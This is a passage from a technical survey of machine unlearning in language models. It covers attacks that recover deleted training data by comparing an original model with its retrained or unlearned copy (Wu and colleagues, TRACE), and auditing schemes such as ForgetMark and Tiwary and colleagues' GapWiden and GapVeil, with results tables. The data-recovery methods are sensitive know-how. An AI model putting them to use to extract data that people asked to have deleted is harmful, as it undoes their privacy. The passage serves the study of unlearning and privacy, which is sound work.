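| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | Recovered in full (%) | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | Overlap | 0.420 | 0.588 | 0.641 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | Recovered in full (%) | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
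| Synthetic patient records | Overlap | 0.170 | 0.320 | 0.457 |
| Synthetic patient records | Recovered in full (%) | 0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

The retrained model alone leaked very little about the forgotten data, as it should. But the two models together leaked more than the earlier model did alone, so releasing the retrained model made the forgotten data easier to recover for anyone who had kept the earlier one.

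In the birthplace example, Leeds is the only answer that is less likely under the reference than under the original model, so it must be the one the forget set taught. An observer could infer this even if the original had not learned the fact well enough to put Leeds first. If the original gave Leeds 0.30 and London 0.50, its top answer would be wrong, but the observer could still see that Leeds had dropped to 0.10 while York had risen.

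No choice of reference can stop an observer who compares the original and later models from detecting that something was removed. A clean model differs from the original in whatever the original learned from the forget set, and the observer is looking for that difference. The only way to hide it is to keep the later model's answers on the forget data close to the original's, which means the model has not unlearned. A closer match to the clean model can even make the removal easier to detect, because an exact match leaves little in the comparison except the effect of the forget data, while a stand-in reference with its own mistakes adds unrelated changes.

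Wu and colleagues tested whether a developer could hide the removal by deliberately adding unrelated changes. When they retrained the model, they included extra material on subjects such as law and physics. Even with ten times as much extra material as forgotten data, recovery fell only slightly. They also added random noise to the training updates, as methods based on differential privacy do. Enough noise reduced recovery to about what could be recovered from the earlier model alone, but with that much noise the model learned hardly anything from the retained data.

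The earlier model was already the main source of the leak, and comparing it with the later one helped the observer less when the earlier model had memorised the data very thoroughly. The models were also fairly small and had learned the forget set in fine-tuning, and the observer had to know how each text began.

A more recent attack, *TRACE* (2026), drops that last requirement. It reconstructs unlearned text from the differences between the weights of saved copies, without any prior knowledge of the data. It targets approximate unlearning rather than retraining, and worked across several models, datasets and unlearning methods. Developers often keep such copies to audit a model or restore an earlier version. For a deletion to protect someone, the developer therefore also has to secure or destroy the old copies, but nobody can recall weights that are already public.

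### Evidence that a deletion took place

The same comparison could also show the person who asked for the deletion that the model has changed. *ForgetMark* (2026) deliberately creates a trace of unlearning so that developers can prove a model is theirs. The developer makes the model unlearn particular answers to a small set of questions, then checks whether a suspected copy also gives those answers unusually low probabilities.

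Tiwary and colleagues want developers to be able to show that they carried out a deletion without revealing it to outsiders. They call the first property auditability and measure it with a statistic that the developer computes from both models. For a question x and its answer y, the statistic is

G(x, y) = average over answer tokens t of [ln p_orig(t) − ln p_θ(t)]

where each probability is conditional on the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. G is zero if unlearning has not changed the answer's probability and positive if it has made the answer less likely. A method's auditability is the chance that a random forget example has a higher G than a random retained one, so 1 means the two groups separate perfectly and 0.5 means they do not separate at all. The researchers also tried three other measures of change, such as KL divergence, and used whichever separated the groups best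 for each method.

They applied this to eleven unlearning methods. The table gives some results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. The forget score is the share of key words from the correct answers that the model no longer produces, and the retain score is the share it still produces for other authors. The privacy score comes from the attack on odd-looking answers and is 1 when the attack does no better than chance.

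| Method | Forget | Retain | Privacy | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 0.76 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Average with both added stages | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

No method did well on all four measures. UNDIAL left a clear audit signal without making its answers look odd, but it lost half of the knowledge it was meant to retain. RMU kept that knowledge, but the attack detected the unlearning. Gradient ascent had poor auditability because it changed retained answers as well as forgotten ones.

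High auditability doesn't imply a good match, because G measures distance from the original model and is higher when the student overshoots. In the birthplace example, G for Leeds is 2.2 nats if the student matches the reference and 9.1 nats if it overshoots. G can also be close to zero after a perfect deletion. If articles about the family let a clean model give Leeds a probability of 0.60, G is only 0.4 nats, which may be hard to tell from ordinary variation in retained answers. The person who asked for the deletion would then have almost no evidence of it, even though the developer had done exactly what they asked.

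Tiwary and colleagues point out the same conflict in KGA, a 2023 method that trains the unlearned model to behave like models that never saw the data. Making the unlearned model more like a clean model also reduces the difference that an audit relies on.

Their own solution, in the last row of the table, has two stages. The first, GapWiden, is extra training for methods whose audit signal is too weak. It continues until G averages six nats on the forget answers, while keeping G near zero on the retained ones. At six nats, each token of a forgotten answer is about 400 times less likely than before. The probability of "Leeds" would fall from 90% to 0.2%, far below the reference's 10%, so this stage overshoots by design. It also makes the model easier to attack. After gradient ascent on a three-billion-parameter model, the attack's AUC was 10 percentage points away from chance, and GapWiden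 increased that distance to 30 points.

### Answers from the original model

The second stage, GapVeil, hides the overshoot by no longer letting the unlearned model write the answers. When a user asks a question, the system works as follows:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system calculates G for the draft using both models, and sends the draft to the user if G is below a threshold.
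3. Otherwise, the original model tries again with the content words of the rejected draft blocked, up to three more times.
4. If every draft fails, the system sends the one with the lowest G.

The unlearned model serves only as a detector, so users get the original model's knowledge back except where the detector blocks it. This is why the retain score rises from 0.63 to 0.96 in the table.

The privacy score of 0.99 overstates privacy because it counts any AUC below 50% as perfect, although an attacker could reverse the ranking. When the researchers measured distance from chance in either direction on the three-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 10 to 37 points from 50% before GapVeil and 11 to 15 points afterwards. The worst methods improved greatly, but gradient ascent, which started 10 points away, did not improve.

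Blocking words can itself leave traces. One question asks whether Hina Ameen, the invented geology author, holds a formal teaching position. The original model answers yes and names her university. With GapVeil, the system answered that she has no ties to any educational institution. A retrained model might have guessed either way. But if the system tends to reject the true answer to a yes-or-no question, an observer who knows how it works could learn something from its answer.

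GapVeil also works badly when the forget and retain sets are similar. In the BBC news articles, the two sets are about the same size and share many names and themes. The detector rejected correct answers about retained articles, so the average retain score fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Auditability rose from 0.85 to 0.99.

As with datamodel corrections applied to a running model, the main drawback is that the original model stays in use and keeps everything it learned from the forget set. The audit compares this model with an unlearned one that no longer writes any answers, so a perfect score shows that the developer has trained a model to reject the data, but not that the data has left the system people are using.

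Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with the weights might exploit the enlarged gap to extract the data that a user asked to delete. They therefore consider the method unsafe for open-weight models and assume that the developer keeps both sets of weights secret. The user then has to trust the developer's audit result, because an independent auditor could check it only with access to both models, and that access lets an observer recover forgotten text.
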